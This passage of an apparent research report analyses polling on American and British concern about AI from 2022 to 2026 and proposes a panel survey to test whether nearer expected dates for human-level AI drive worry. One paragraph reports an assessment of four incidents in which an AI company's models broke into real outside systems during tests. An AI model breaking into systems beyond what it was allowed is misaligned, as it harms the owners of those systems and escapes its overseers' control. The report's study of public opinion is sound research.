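The timing of ChatGPT's release fits the 2023 jump in concern well. Pew surveyed people from 12 to 18 December 2022, after the release, and found almost the same level of concern as in 2021, so the release didn't alarm people immediately. Concern rose over the next seven months, as the public heard more about chatbots.

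Most of the people who became concerned had probably not used ChatGPT. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 18% of Americans had done so by July 2023. A week or two later, 52% were more concerned than excited, so at least 34% of adults must have felt that way without having tried it. Their concern presumably came more from what they had heard about AI than from what they had seen it do.

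Pew's measure of concern about AI leveled off after 2023, even though the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% that year to 48% in 2026. ChatGPT may therefore explain a single jump in concern, but it can't explain why Gallup's respondents became more negative again in 2026.

The warnings of 2023 fit the data on fear of extinction better than ChatGPT's release alone does. Britain's 10-point rise came in the year that senior figures in AI signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. In the United States, fear of extinction then fell for more than a year while AI kept improving, as we would expect if the warnings had faded from people's minds. But the effects of the warnings and ChatGPT in 2023 are hard to separate, because the two came within months of each other and the chatbots made the warnings more newsworthy.

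The warnings of September 2026 reached a far larger audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives in a post that had drawn over 110 million views, according to Axios. The polls that followed found a great deal of fear, but we have no August poll that asked the same question, so we can't say how much of it was new.

Warnings could also explain the political split, if liberals believe them and conservatives don't. Engagious (2026), a political consultancy, tested the message that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the same round of research, people supported six policies on AI whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

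Liberals may instead be reacting to who is in power. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose by 20 points between 2024 and 2026, to 74%, while the share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Donald Trump became president between the two surveys. A person who stopped trusting the government to prevent a catastrophe could become more worried even if she still expected human-level AI at the same date. If nearer dates caused the rise among liberals, liberals must have brought their dates forward much more than conservatives did, or reacted to them much more strongly. Both are possible, but there is no evidence yet for either.

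Fear for jobs explains the recent worsening of opinion about AI better than it explains fear of extinction. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in the year to March 2026. Over the same year, the share of employed people concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Gallup found similar changes among young adults, who became 11 percentage points more likely to see more harm than good from AI and 13 points more likely to expect it to reduce jobs. These changes happened in the same groups in the same year, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other.

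YouGov found that 35% of American workers were concerned about losing their job or hours to AI in July 2023, and the same share were in June 2025. There is no figure from before ChatGPT, so job fears could have risen in early 2023 and contributed to that year's jump, but they did not follow later changes in fear of extinction. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% to 31%. Fear of extinction rose in the last few months of that period. If worry about jobs were driving fear of extinction, the two should have moved together.

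In the Pew data, too, the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose by 7 points between 2024 and 2026, but the share who were more concerned than excited rose by only 1 point.

The AI agent incidents of summer and autumn 2026 came too late to explain most of these changes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. The company disclosed them between 30 July and 9 September. Quinnipiac had recorded its rise by March, Pew's last survey was in June, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* had reported Gallup's 2026 results by 29 July.

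The incidents could have raised worry from August onwards, but they should mainly have raised fear of AI acting on its own. In mid-September, most Americans told CBS News they worried about this. Few people seem to have had this kind of AI in mind earlier in the year. When Pew asked in February what kind of AI people thought of first, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and fewer than 0.5% named AI agents.

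General opinion on Quinnipiac's measure hadn't worsened further by September, so any effect of the incidents was probably limited to fears about control and survival. No pollster had asked about those fears in the same words just before the incidents.

None of the four explanations accounts for every change. In the most plausible combination, ChatGPT and the warnings caused the jump in 2023, concern about jobs caused much of the turn against AI in 2025 and 2026, and warnings or politics increased liberals' fear of extinction. Nearer dates could have contributed at any point, but every change in the data can be explained without them.

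### What can be said now

More Americans felt uneasy about AI in summer 2023 than at the end of 2022, and by Pew's measure that unease has lasted. Fear that AI will end humanity was no higher in June 2025 than in April 2023. By September 2026, it had risen sharply among liberals but was about the same among conservatives. In Britain, AI moved up the list of threats to human survival in 2023.

It is still unknown whether AI catastrophe feels nearer than it did in 2022. The figures that put a date on extinction from AI come from one month in 2023, so they can't show a change. Inferring the change from the rise in worry would assume the link between dates and worry that the argument is supposed to establish. People may well feel that catastrophe is closer, and a poll that asked them directly might show this.

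### The study that would settle it

Surveying the same people repeatedly could measure whether their expected dates change and whether their level of worry then changes too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has shown that this is practical. It interviewed 1,330 Americans about AI in February and March 2026, and 93% of them answered again in June and July.

Following the same people also gives more precise results. When Annenberg compared the two full samples, opposition to new data centres in people's own area had risen by 11.8 points over those four months, with a margin of error of about 4.9 points. When it compared each person's answers, the rise was 12.5 points, with a margin of 3.6. The same people's views of AI's impact on the country over the next ten years hardly changed, so an ordinary news cycle can change opinion about a local building project without changing expectations for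 the decade.

Each survey in the new study would need to ask about:

- whether and when human-level AI will arrive, with a definition, and with "never", "already here" and "don't know" as options
- the chance of an AI catastrophe by fixed years, such as 2030, 2035 and 2050, and the chance that one ever happens
- how worried people are about that catastrophe
- the rival explanations, including their use of AI, the warnings and incidents they have heard about, fears for their own job, and trust in the government.

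Half the panel, chosen at random, should answer the questions about worry before the questions about dates, because naming a year for catastrophe might itself make people more worried. The researchers should also question some new people each time, since answering the same questions every few months could make panel members pay more attention to AI than the public does.

Testing whether nearer dates cause worry requires at least three surveys of the same people. If nearer dates do cause worry, people who bring forward their expected date for human-level AI between the first and second surveys should be more worried in the third than people who began with the same date and level of worry but didn't change their date. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2035 should rise too. If warnings cause worry directly, people who heard them should become more worried even when their dates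 stay the same.

The panel would have to be large, because many people's answers wander for no reason. In the Annenberg panel, answers to the same question four months apart had correlations of between 0.55 and 0.66. Suppose the correlation for worry is 0.6, half the panel is worried, and a fifth of members bring their date forward by several years. To have an 80% chance of detecting that this makes 5 more in every 100 of them worried, the study would need

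N = (2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4) / 0.05)² × (1/0.2 + 1/0.8)

or about 3,900 people. If the sample needed as much weighting as Annenberg's, the number would be about 6,500, roughly five times the size of its panel.

The researchers could add an experiment to the panel by showing a random half of its members a credible forecast and checking months later whether their expected dates had changed. They should also include people who expect AI to go well, because a nearer date may make these people more hopeful and so offset other people's worry in the average.

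Annenberg could immediately ask its panel members again about AI's impact over the next ten years. They last answered on or before 19 July 2026, 11 days before Anthropic's first disclosure, so new answers would show how much the same people's views had changed since the incidents and the September warnings. Annenberg has no earlier answers from them about extinction or the arrival of human-level AI. For extinction, the quickest check would be to repeat Elsey and Moss's two questions from April 2023 with the same wording and sampling method, adding fixed calendar years for future comparisons.
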